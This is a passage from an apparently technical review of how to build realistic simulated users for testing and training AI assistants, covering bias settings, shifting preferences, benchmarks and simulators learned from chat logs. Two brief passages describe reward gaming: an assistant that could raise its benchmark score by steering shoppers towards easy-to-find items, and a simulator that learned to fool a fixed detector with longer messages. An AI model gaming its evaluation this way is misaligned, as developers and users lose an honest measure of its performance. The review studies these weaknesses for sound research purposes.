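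Different personas also responded to the same setting in almost the same way. That is convenient for an experimenter, but real people differ in how easily they are swayed. To simulate a population, a designer would have to give each simulated person their own level of bias, and *CoBRA* does not provide the human data needed to choose those levels.

Researchers cannot simply take bias levels from the original experiments either, as the framing test shows. In the classic version, people choose between a safe and a risky programme against a disease that threatens 600 lives. One group reads about lives saved and another about deaths, and the bias is the difference between the groups' choices. *CoBRA* puts both wordings in one question and asks whether the simulated person prefers a programme that saves 200 people or one in which 400 die. The two outcomes are the same, so the index measures a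 liking for positive wording rather than a shift towards or away from risk, and a score of 2.6 has no counterpart in the classic results.

### Whether the bias carries over to conversation

A setting is useful only if it still works outside the test that produced it. Liu and colleagues set levels of framing bias with questions about insurance, then gave the same simulated people the disease questions. Those with more bias on the first test also had more on the second, with rank correlations above 0.96. But the two tests have the same format and the same five answers, so this only shows that the settings carry over to a similar test.

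In a harder test, five simulated users with different settings for following the crowd read up to 15 gloomy social media posts and then each wrote one. The higher the setting, the more negative their posts became, which is encouraging because nobody had calibrated the setting on writing. When the researchers instead told the model that it had "no", "little", "some" or "much" of the bias, the four versions behaved much alike. However, the test covered single posts rather than conversations, and it had no human posts for comparison.

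In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people each talk to a chatbot and then make one of six decisions. Three of the decisions tested framing, and three tested status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one already has, such as a current job. Before the decision, half of the people answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The other half had to compare performers by number of shows, pay and star rating, with each performer described in terms of the previous ones, and then remember the details of the last. This second group found its task considerably more demanding.

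Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each participant's demographic details and conversation up to the decision, and had them choose in the participant's place. The table shows the size of each bias for people and for GPT-4.1 with a neutral prompt, measured by Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. It is 0 if the wording or the status quo makes no difference and about 3.14 if it reverses everyone's choice.

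| Decision | People, easy chat | People, demanding chat | GPT-4.1, easy chat | GPT-4.1, demanding chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: risky or safe plan | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| Framing: distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Framing: mention of the environment | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 1.98 |
| Status quo: safety budget | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.89 |
| Status quo: investment | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
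| Status quo: college job | 0.46 | 0.58 | 2.78 | 2.77 |

In people, two of the three framing effects were larger after the demanding chat, while status quo bias hardly changed. Pilli and Nallur report both increases as statistically significant, but their margins of error look about half as wide as they should be for roughly 44 people per group. With margins of the right width, neither increase would be significant on its own. Earlier experiments also found that mental load strengthens framing effects, so the effect may well be real, but a designer shouldn't copy its size from this study.

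After the demanding chat, the effects in the three framing decisions ranged from 0.14 to 0.73, so a simulated user with one level of framing bias would be swayed too easily in some conversations and not easily enough in others. It would be safer to set the level using decisions similar to those the user will face. A simulated airline customer, for example, should be calibrated on decisions about fares rather than epidemics.

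GPT-4.1 usually showed the same biases as people, but much more strongly. For the college job, the human effect of 0.46 corresponds to 61% of people choosing a job when they already held it and 39% choosing it when they held the other one. The model's effect of 2.78 corresponds to about 99% and 1%. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0, which exaggerates slight leanings and may explain part of the difference. A companion paper, Pilli and Nallur's *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), concludes from what appears to be the same status quo experiment that the models reproduced human biases "with precision". At most, the models reproduced which biases people showed, but not how strong those biases were.

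Telling GPT-4.1 in the prompt to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases made it less like people. It showed a very strong status quo bias in the investment decision (2.77), where people had almost none. Across the twelve combinations of decision and chat type, people showed no clear bias in six. The model was biased in five of those six with this prompt, and in three with the neutral one.

The models also had trouble reproducing the effects of mental load. After the demanding chat, GPT-4.1 with the neutral prompt became more biased in the risky-plan decision, as people did, but less biased in the environmental decision. GPT-5 tended to change in the opposite direction from people, although six decisions are too few to be sure. Replacing the participants' side of the conversation with random text barely affected how well GPT-4.1 predicted their choices, so the model seems to have responded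 to the kind of conversation rather than to anything the person said.

This is less surprising given that the demanding chat fills up a person's working memory, while a language model can still read every word of it. A designer who wants a simulated customer to be more easily swayed after twenty minutes of comparing fares has to program that change, either by limiting what the customer remembers or by raising her bias setting as the conversation gets harder. Raising the bias setting requires a rule for which biases to raise and by how much, and there is not yet enough human data to write one with confidence.

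## Users who do not fully know what they want or who change their minds

Memory limits and bias settings make a simulated customer worse at getting what she wants, but she still wants something definite throughout the conversation. Many real customers have half-formed preferences or change their minds, and in a transcript either can look exactly like a slip.

### Three reasons to say one thing and then another

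A hypothetical shopper asks an assistant for a red walking jacket costing up to £80. When the assistant finds very few, she says she meant £180 and left out a digit. The assistant then asks what kind of hood she would like. She says any hood will do, but when she sees a jacket whose hood fits over a cycling helmet, she wants that one. Then a friend calls off their walking holiday. She will now wear the jacket mostly to the office, so she asks for navy instead of red.

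Each time, she says one thing and later another. When she said £80, she misstated a preference she had already settled, because she never meant to stop there. "Any hood will do" was true when she said it, since she had not yet formed a preference about hoods. She also wanted red when she said so, but later changed her mind.

An assistant that follows her latest message will get this purchase right, but it may go wrong later if it remembers all three statements in the same way. Red is still a sensible guess the next time she buys walking gear, but £80 was only a typing error. Following the latest message would also have failed if the typing error had come last, for example if she had written £180 and then £18.

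A designer can distinguish wrong reports, unformed preferences and changes of mind by storing three things for each feature of the jacket: the value the user wants, whether she is aware of wanting it, and what she tells the assistant. A real transcript shows only the last of these. In a wrong report, she is aware of what she wants but tells the assistant something else. If she has not yet formed a preference, the program records her as unaware of it. When she changes her mind, the value she wants changes. Repeating questions at different intervals can separate error from change across a group of people, but a single conversation rarely can, so the designer has to decide which of the three to simulate.

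### Features a shopper has not thought about

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built simulated shoppers who are unaware of part of what they want. In their model, CoPref, each shopper has a target item, such as one particular jacket, and that item's features determine all her preferences. At turn t, she is aware of only some of these features, which make up her preference state Sₜ, a subset of the full set of features F. If hoods are not in Sₜ, she can't answer a question about hoods or use them to choose between two jackets.

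The preference state grows when the assistant helps the user form a preference. The help needed depends on the feature. CoPref classifies features using three categories that economists devised to describe what a buyer needs to judge a product.

| Type of feature | Example | Does a question unlock it? | Do example items? | Does an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: she can say at once | Price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
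| Experience: she has to see real items | Shape of the hood | No | Yes | No |
| Credence: she needs technical knowledge | Viscose or lyocell fabric | No | No | Yes |

A language model writes the shopper's messages, but the program gives it only the current preference state, so the model can't reveal a preference too early.

To find out whether people behave like this, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference straight away, or ask for examples or a technical explanation and then try again. Everyone asked for help at least once. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples, and in 75% after asking for an explanation. They needed help with different features, and no feature except gender fell into the same category for everyone.

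The two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference and helped everyone who asked, so the study can't show how many people would have written something if the researchers had just asked again without helping.

Saracay and colleagues then used the model in CoShop, a test of shopping assistants with 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target, which is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The average clothes shopper starts out aware of about 4 of the 37 features that matter for her target. The assistant talks to each shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences she has by then, and the assistant succeeds if she picks the target.

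Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time with CoPref shoppers. Part of that drop comes from having to ask, and the results for GPT-5.2 help separate this from other causes. That model succeeded 57.0% of the time when a question could bring out any preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. None of the five models tested volunteered technical explanations. When the researchers replaced the assistant's descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%, so the assistants' incomplete descriptions were part of the problem.

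Saracay and colleagues partly guessed what these shoppers don't know, though, by inferring it from purchase records. A feature counts as a search feature if the customer buys items with it more often than their share of the catalogue would suggest, and as a credence feature if it is rare or the customer tends to avoid it. By this rule, all the shoppers need an explanation before they can want vegan clothing, and all the readers need one before they can have a preference about the author. The program also has to identify which feature the assistant is asking about, and did so correctly for only 74% of questions, so some good questions will have had no effect.

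Other simplifications make the simulated shoppers easier to help than real people. A shopper always forms a preference after one suitable question, example or explanation, and she never forgets or revises it.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made discovery more gradual. Its simulated users want a piece of writing or a drawing, and their preferences form a tree that runs from general to specific, for example from an animal to a pet to a cat. A user can discover only the next step down from something she already knows. Near misses can also add to a score. When the score passes a randomly drawn threshold, the preference moves from undiscovered to emerging, when she can only hint at it, and later to discovered.

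Kim and colleagues acknowledge assuming that users only discover preferences they were already disposed to have, and CoPref makes the same assumption. The assistant can therefore bring out a user's liking for cats but can't create one.

### Confident answers without self-knowledge

If the assistant asks a simulated shopper in CoPref about a feature outside its preference state, the shopper can't give an answer, whereas real people often answer such questions even when they don't know what they want.

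*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 people in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible reason for a choice instead of observing the real one. Their explanations are right when the plausible reason happens to be the real one.

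People can even explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their "choice" with details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

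The same group found this effect among shoppers. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues had 180 supermarket customers taste two jams or smell two teas, choose one, then try it again and explain their choice. Before the second try, the researchers secretly switched the contents of the jars. Customers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

These experiments involve small choices between unfamiliar options and mostly concern people's reasons, so they don't show that people are equally wrong about their budget or shoe size. But they do suggest that a simulated shopper with no preference about hoods should sometimes make one up when the assistant asks, and sound sure of it. A designer could give her a fixed chance of doing so, but couldn't take the figure from the sweater study, because it explicitly offered participants a way to say they were unsure. An assistant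 would learn more about such a shopper by showing her two jackets than by asking another question.

### A random process for changes of mind

In CoPref and *DiscoverLLM*, the user learns more about her preferences, which stay fixed. To simulate a user who changes her mind, a designer has to let the preferences v change. The simplest way is to update v with a random process after each message from the assistant.

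1. With probability h, the user changes her mind.
2. If she does, the program picks one of the features she is aware of. Features she cares less about have a higher chance.
3. The program draws a new value for that feature from a list of plausible alternatives, favouring ones close to the old value. A £180 limit is more likely to become £200 than £500.
4. The user keeps the new value until her next change of mind, and the language model puts the change into words.

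The last step is what separates this process from random preference, in which a person draws a preference order afresh on every occasion.

A constant h would make her as likely to change her mind after "You're welcome" as after hearing that her favourite jacket has sold out. Triggers fix this:

hₜ = 1 − (1 − h₀)(1 − a₁x₁)(1 − a₂x₂)…

Here h₀ is the background chance of a change, xⱼ is 1 if trigger j has just occurred and 0 otherwise, and aⱼ is the chance that this trigger changes her mind. Suppose h₀ is 1%, a sold-out favourite has a 50% chance of changing her mind, and news of a feature she had not considered has a 20% chance. After a message with both, the chance of a change is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 60%. Over ten messages with no trigger, the chance of at least one change is about 10%.

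Those values are invented, and there is little human data to replace them. The best available figure comes from the study by Kim and colleagues, in which 75 people each wrote a story, poem or essay with an assistant over at least eight turns. Four of the 75 conversations (5.3%) contained a genuine reversal, such as from free verse to rhyme. Assuming eight turns and an equal chance of reversal at each, the rate is about 0.7% per turn, though with so few cases anything from 0.2% to 1.7% is plausible. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers checked only the conversations that a language model had flagged. People buying a jacket with their own money may also behave quite differently from people paid a small fee to write a poem.

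### How benchmarks schedule changes

Benchmarks include far more changes than that, because a test in which 19 out of 20 users never change their minds would show little about how assistants cope. In the main experiment of *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), every conversation had up to seven turns and included two revisions, two details that the user revealed late, and two switches to a new task. The researchers started with existing problems that had known answers, kept the original request for the last turn, and had a model invent earlier values for the user to abandon. For example, a user whose final request is for a restaurant in Brooklyn might begin by asking for one in New York.

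IntentFlux, the benchmark in *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also starts from a known final request. Each edit adds, deletes or replaces one of the user's goals. Each goal has its own queue of edits, and at each turn the program takes the next edit from one of the queues and a language model words it. In the hardest version, the user abandons up to five values per goal and withdraws up to five requests. These conversations averaged 37 turns in a trial of the benchmark.

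Assistants do badly when users change their minds, and the length of these conversations does not fully explain why. In one comparison, the average score was 0.778 when the user gave the whole request at once, 0.734 when the conversation was long but nothing changed, and 0.469 when the user made changes.

These benchmarks fix in advance how many times the user changes her mind, and nothing the assistant says triggers a change. The last value she gives is always the right one, and the dialogue need not show whether the earlier value was a slip or a real preference. An assistant trained on such conversations could learn to always follow the newest instruction, and would then search for jackets at £18 even when that price was a slip.

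Users also consider changes that they never make. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had users propose a change and then accept or reject it. In one example, a user working out the price of four bags wonders about buying two instead. Across eight models, average accuracy was 55.4% with no interruption, 51.0% when the user only asked two clarifying questions, 49.9% when the user accepted the change, and 47.4% when the user rejected it. A test would miss this weakness if its simulated users never thought out loud.

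*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants, makes what the simulated user asks for depend on what the assistant says. One simulated shopper wants strawberry protein powder but will settle for vanilla if the assistant tells her that strawberry is unavailable. She also wants a 19-serving pack, but says so only if the assistant mentions that size. Each rule always applies when its condition is met, and she never changes her request at random. Neither rule strictly changes what she wants, because she still prefers strawberry and would take it if it came back into stock, and she had not yet formed a preference about pack size.

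A language model has to follow such rules reliably, or the test will measure the simulator's mistakes as well as the assistant's. In *ACCORD*, a second call to a language model checks each reply against the user's instructions, and the simulator can rewrite a faulty reply up to five times. The researchers also ran eight tests on the simulated user's messages. GPT-5.1 played the user in the experiments, and the table shows its pass rate on each of six of these tests.

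| What the simulated user should do | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| State preferences that match her instructions | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Object when an option contradicts a preference she has stated | 96.8% | 77.7% |
| Accept her second choice when the first is unavailable | 96.8% | 88.9% |
| Keep her second choice to herself until then | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| Reveal a triggered preference when the assistant mentions it | 78.2% | 75.0% |
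| Keep a triggered preference to herself until then | 99.7% | 95.7% |

The simulated user thus failed to reveal a triggered preference in about a quarter of the cases where it should have. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best assistant overall, satisfied only about 23% of the triggered preferences in the shopping tasks. The simulator's omissions may explain some of the failures, but not most of them.

In the travel tasks, the simulated user also let 22% of contradictions pass. *ACCORD* counts this as a fault, and it may well come from language models' usual tendency to agree. But the supermarket customers missed at least two-thirds of the switched jams and teas. A simulated user who catches every contradiction would be more alert than people, at least about tastes they have just formed.

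Preferences also change between conversations. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 56 simulated users more than 2,000 preferences in total, and adds, deletes or modifies some of them between tasks. Many of the changes have a reason: one user starts to find fruit teas too sweet and asks for only watermelon from then on, and others might eat lighter meals while they are ill. The assistant has to infer the changes from past chats and orders, which also contain irrelevant purchases and passing whims. The benchmark therefore comes closer than the others to testing whether an assistant can tell a new preference from noise.

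The program never shows these preferences to the model that plays the user, so the model can't leak them. If the assistant asks the user what she likes, she says "whatever" or "you decide". She accepts anything that meets her explicit request, so she won't object to a dish she has stopped liking.

*VitaBench 2.0* reviewed all the chat and order histories by hand. For IntentFlux, Zhang and colleagues audited a sample of 100 messages and found that 96% expressed the scheduled edit faithfully. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, only 44% of conversations with 20 edits would be free of them. Most of the mistakes probably did no lasting harm, because another audit recovered the intended final request in 95% of the test tasks. Designers should check both the individual messages and the final request, since a simulated user can end up with the right request after changing her mind in ways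 that nobody planned.

### Whether people change their minds at random

A random process describes people fairly well when nothing happens between two measurements, as it did the students who chose between drugs. But a great deal happens between one answer and the next in a conversation with an assistant.

*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compared what programmers said they wanted from a conversation with the prompts they then wrote. When they departed from their stated intention, they usually did so in the second prompt, right after the first answer. A constant chance of departing at each turn would spread the departures more evenly. This is only indirect evidence of when users change their minds, because a programmer who stops asking for code and starts asking what it means may still want the same program.

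The direction of a change also depends on what people have just seen. Psychologists such as Baruch Fischhoff and James Bettman have argued that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one from whatever is in front of them when asked. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price and say whether they would pay it for each of six products. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Those with digits in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

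The overall level of the prices was arbitrary, but their order made sense. A designer can imitate this by setting the price a simulated shopper will pay for item i to m × qᵢ, where qᵢ is how good she thinks the item is and m depends on the first price she sees. Suppose q is 1 for a plain jacket and 1.5 for a better one. If an expensive first suggestion raises m from £60 to £120, the price she will pay rises from £60 to £120 for the plain jacket and from £90 to £180 for the better one. The random process described above changes one value at a time, so it could raise her price for the plain jacket to £120 while she would still pay only £90 for the better one.

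The size of this effect is disputed. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only very weak effects of arbitrary numbers on what people would pay for ordinary goods. A designer who uses the formula should therefore start with a small shift in m and measure the actual shift in people, rather than copy the threefold difference between the students.

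A random process also leaves out the effect of what people believe they chose earlier. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that people who had unknowingly been given the face they rejected became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. A shopper might likewise come to prefer navy partly because the assistant's summary wrongly listed it as her choice.

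Benchmarks leave out this kind of influence because grading requires a right answer, as it does in *τ-bench*. The right answer is the target item in CoShop and the final request in IntentFlux, and both are fixed before the assistant writes anything. If the assistant's first suggestion helps to determine what the shopper wants, two assistants could lead her to different jackets and leave her equally satisfied. An assistant could also improve its score by steering her towards whatever is easiest to find. A designer could test for this by running the same simulated shopper several times, changing the order of the jackets each time, and counting how often she ends up wanting the one the assistant showed her first.

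## Learning human imperfection from recorded behaviour

All the methods so far require the designer to decide what goes wrong for a simulated user, and usually how often. The alternative is to train the simulator on what real users wrote or chose, so that it learns their imperfections from the data. Given enough real conversations, a model can learn behaviour the designer never noticed, such as abandoning a conversation halfway through.

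### Training on the user's side of the conversation

Developers usually train a chatbot to predict the assistant's side of a conversation. Naous and colleagues instead trained their simulator, UserLM, to predict the user's side. They used about 344,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs.

1. GPT-4o reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out the details.
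2. A program turns every user message into a training example, which consists of the summary, the conversation up to that point and the message itself.
3. The program adds one more example per conversation, in which the user answers the assistant's last reply with a marker that ends the conversation.
4. The model learns to give the real messages as high a probability as possible.

The last step minimises

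L = −Σₜ log P(uₜ | g, hₜ),

where uₜ is the user's real message at turn t, g is the summary and hₜ is the conversation so far. The imperfections come in here. If someone typed "recieve", L is lower when the model expects the misspelling than when it expects the correct word.

UserLM varied its opening messages about as much as people do. It was also much better than prompted models at recognising when the real user had stopped, scoring 63.5 out of 100, while they scored at most 15. The prompted models had already been instructed to make occasional typos and spread their requests over several messages.

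The sharp drop in the assistant's score when UserLM replaced GPT-4o as the user may be partly due to UserLM straying from its task. UserLM passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also often added its own demands, such as a ban on Python's built-in min and max functions. Real users leave things out and add demands too, but not necessarily as often.

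### A test with 283 people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* provides the best evidence that learned simulators are useful. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user, and then tested the resulting assistants with people. The simulators all started from the same language model. After each training conversation, two judge models scored how helpful the assistant had been, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

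One simulator was a role-playing model prompted to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes, such as misspelling words, getting dates wrong or asking unclear questions. The other was a user model trained on WildChat in much the same way as UserLM.

The researchers then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and talked for at least five turns with two unnamed assistants side by side. At each turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

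People preferred the assistant trained with the learned user model to the one trained with the role-playing model in 57.3% of comparisons (95% interval 53.4% to 61.1%). They preferred it to the original assistant in 58.1% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the role-playing model, which had been told to make mistakes, won only 50.6% of its comparisons with the original, so that training had no measurable benefit for people.

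But the two simulators differed in their opening messages as well as in how they made mistakes. Conversations with the learned user model began with a message from a real WildChat user, while the role-playing model wrote its own. The researchers didn't separate the effects of these two differences in the test on people, but they did on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and judge models compare it with a checklist.

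| How the assistant practised | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.1% |
| With the role-playing model | 53.6% |
| With the role-playing model, after a real opening message | 56.6% |
| Same, with a random persona each time | 57.7% |
| With the learned user model, after a real opening message | 61.5% |
| By writing single replies in real conversations, with no simulator | 61.0% |

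Real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the role-playing model and the learned user model. The remaining 4.9 points are still a clear advantage for the learned model, but the 57.3% in the test on people probably overstates how much its later messages contributed.

The personas, which included the careless typist and the impatient user described earlier, added little. In direct comparisons, the assistant exposed to them won 51.0% of the time against the one that was not, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

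The benefit that people noticed may come largely from exposure to real users' words, whether or not a simulator supplies them. The assistant in the last row of the table never practised on a simulator, but learned to write the next reply in real conversations. It did about as well on WildBench as the one trained with the learned user model. The researchers point out that WildBench suits this method because it also asks for a single reply in a real conversation. The assistant trained with the learned user model did better when both talked to simulated users, but no people tried the one trained without a simulator.

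The choice of writing tasks also favoured the learned user model. On WildBench, the assistant trained with that model had one of its largest leads in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and no clear lead in mathematics or coding. The study covered only English and used small assistants. It gives developers a good reason to prefer learned simulators for open-ended conversation, but it doesn't show which of the learned user's habits produced the gains.

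### Learning to type like a person

Chat logs contain plenty of surface imperfections, such as typos, fragments and missing punctuation, which affect how users express their choices. They also contain plenty of imperfect judgment, which affects the choices themselves. A simulator can learn the surface imperfections without learning the imperfect judgment.

In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from conversations between businesses' customer-service agents and users of a mobile app. In a test on 500 of these sessions, annotators saw one conversation with a real customer and one with a simulated customer, and had to say which was real. They were right more than 98% of the time when general-purpose models simulated the customer. This fell to 61.8% with a model trained only to predict customers' messages, and to 49.5%, no better than guessing, with the full TRACER simulator.

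The annotators also gave their reasons for calling a customer non-human, and could choose several. The table shows how often they gave each of five reasons.

| Reason | Gemini | Doubao Pro | Doubao Character | Message prediction only | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human imperfection | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
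| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 82.2% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Structure too neat | 43.4% | 50.6% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 17.0% |
| Out of character | 38.4% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 1.4% |

The figures for missing imperfection partly reflect the annotators' instructions. Their guide listed typos, filler words and slang as signs of a human, and perfect grammar as a sign of AI, though it also noted that a good simulator might add typos on purpose. Even so, the drop from over 90% to 12.2% shows that a simulator can learn messy typing effectively by predicting real messages. The most common remaining complaint about TRACER was excessive cooperation, but this may not reflect a real difference, because the annotators could no longer tell its simulated customers from real ones.

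Matching the human rate of writing errors does not guarantee realistic messages either. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, ran a grammar checker on real and simulated conversations. Real users had an error rate of 9.17, compared with 9.91 for GPT-5.2 with a simple persona and 10.77 for UserLM. But GPT-5.2 wrote 659 words per conversation, while people wrote 150. UserLM wrote only 90, and from a much narrower vocabulary.

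### Learning to decide like a person

In the *TRACER* data, the main decision is whether the customer gives the business their contact details. Real customers did so in 51.2% of the test sessions. The simulator trained only to predict messages did so in 12.2%, although it typed much like a real customer. An assistant that practised on it would therefore meet customers who agree to share their details far less often than real ones do.

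This gap may arise partly because the model is trained to predict messages in conversations that real customers steered, but in use it continues conversations it has steered itself. If it is slightly too reluctant at each turn, the effect builds up over the conversation.

Chen and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning on whole conversations. Claude 4.5 Sonnet first rated each real message from 0, when the customer has left, to 5, when they give their contact details. The simulator then held conversations with a fixed assistant and predicted its own level at each turn. Half the weight in its reward was for finishing at the same level as the real customer. Another 30% was for following a similar path, and the rest was for using the right output format. The reward for the path is

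R = exp(−(D + |T′ − T|) / T),

where T and T′ are the numbers of turns in the real and simulated conversations, and D is the total difference in level after the program has lined up the two paths. The program can match one turn with several, so a customer who takes longer to reach the same level does not add to D. For example, if the real levels are 2, 3, 3, 5 and the simulated ones are 2, 3, 5, D is 0 and the lengths differ by one turn, so R is exp(−1/4), or about 0.78. A simulated customer whose level hardly moves gets only a fifth of R.

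Reinforcement learning raised the share of simulated customers who gave their details to 50.3%, close to the real customers' 51.2%. The simulator's decision matched the corresponding real customer's 79.0% of the time, up from 57.6%. The match rate is more informative, since coin tosses would also produce a share close to 51.2%. It may be somewhat inflated, because each simulated customer's profile included a personality and an initial need that a model had inferred from the early part of the real conversation. A developer simulating new customers would not have that information.

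In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between style and substance in opinions. Models trained to imitate people's comments and reviews copied their tone well but often took the opposite side. HumanLM instead learns to describe the beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and communication style behind a person's reply. A judge model compares each description with what the person wrote, and reinforcement learning rewards accurate descriptions.

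In a test with 111 people, each participant replied to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated replies for similarity to their own. HumanLM's reply came top 41.4% of the time, and those of its two rivals 30.6% and 27.9%. Getting opinions right one reply at a time does not seem to be enough for decisions, however. When Chen and colleagues trained HumanLM on their customer-service data, its customers gave their details in only about 13% of conversations. (It was their own version of a rival method, so it may not show HumanLM at its best.)

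Rewarding simulators for matching one recorded reply can make them too steady, as can choosing them by their accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead use a judge model to assess whether a reply could plausibly have come from that user, given the user's history. The simulator can then vary its answers without losing reward, provided they stay in character. It did better than simulators trained to match recorded replies, according to both human and model ratings.

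None of this shows that learned simulators misjudge things as people do. A log records that a customer gave their phone number, but not whether that was a good idea, so TRACER may have learned when people agree to something without learning which of those decisions they will regret.

### Control against realism

The designer of a scripted simulator knows the simulated user's true preferences. If the code stores how much a traveller values sleep and money, and a random error makes her book the dawn flight, the designer can count the mistake and check whether the assistant caught it. The designer can also double β, the rationality parameter, and see how this affects the assistant. In an airline's records, the same booking could come from someone who misread the time or someone who likes early flights. A simulator learned from such records has no separate setting for rationality, because its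 errors are mixed in with everything else it learned.

Learning from recorded behaviour also requires data from the right people. The learned user model in the test with 283 people was trained on conversations with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. Its designers warn that airline customers may behave quite differently, and that the model would struggle with the long instructions that *τ-bench* gives its customers. As an assistant improves during training, its conversations with the simulator also become unlike any in the logs, and the simulator's reactions to them may be unrealistic.

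Researchers also remove some human behaviour when they clean the data. Chen and colleagues discarded sessions that customers said they had opened by accident and sessions with fewer than three turns. That makes sense for a study of long conversations, but a simulator can't learn from the remaining sessions how often people open the wrong chat or give up after one message.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulator both realistic and controllable. They trained it, UserLM-2.0, first on WildChat and then with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for mentioning everything the task requires and for fooling a detector that separates real users from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. When they left it unchanged, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing much longer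 messages over fewer turns.

A conversation counted as valid if the simulated user covered at least 80% of the requirements, ended the conversation, avoided basic faults such as copying out its instructions, and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time. The best earlier simulator, at 14.1%, was the learned user model that had produced the better assistant in the test on people. A simulator can evidently be useful for training even if it often strays from its instructions, but it would be a poor choice for a benchmark, where an omission by the user can look like a failure by the assistant.

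The reward for covering every requirement also discourages the simulator from forgetting to mention one, as people do. A designer who wants forgetful users could delete some requirements from the instructions before the conversation starts and keep the full list for grading. The simulator would then be faithful to what the user remembers rather than to everything the user needs.

*MIMESIS* combines learning with scripting. Its simulator learns from human conversations and from users' accounts of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. *MIMESIS* adds 13 behaviours that its designers identified in those conversations, such as judging the answer by unstated criteria, gradually raising demands, and refusing to answer clarifying questions. Reinforcement learning rewards the simulator for showing a chosen behaviour naturally and at a suitable moment.

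The study's trained simulators also gave a more realistic picture of how hard the tasks are. On *τ-bench*, an assistant built on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by three leading general-purpose models. With the trained simulators, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real users. But the designers chose which behaviour to practise in each scenario, so the training does not ensure that simulated users show each behaviour as often as real people do.

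To simulate errors of judgment, a designer could start from the design suggested earlier, in which ordinary code makes each choice using an error formula and a language model only puts that choice into words. A learned user model would write the messages, and a checker would reject any that expressed a different choice or added a demand. The designer would need to make sure the checker didn't reject mainly the messiest messages, since that would gradually make the simulated user tidy again.

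The code should also give the user model a measure of how close each choice was, so that the simulated user sounds less sure when the options are close, as people do. The model can't learn this link from ordinary chat logs, because they don't record how close a choice was. Researchers could collect suitable data by having people make choices while talking to an assistant, then asking them to make the same choices again a few weeks later.

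## Checking whether the errors are structured like human errors

Designers who add errors to a simulated user, or train one on real conversations, still have to check whether its errors resemble people's. The overall error rate is the easiest measure to match and the least informative. For example, randomly flipping simulated pupils' answers gave them the same average score as real pupils, but they failed different questions. Designers therefore need several checks, each catching faults that simpler ones miss.

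### Seven checks and their noise floors

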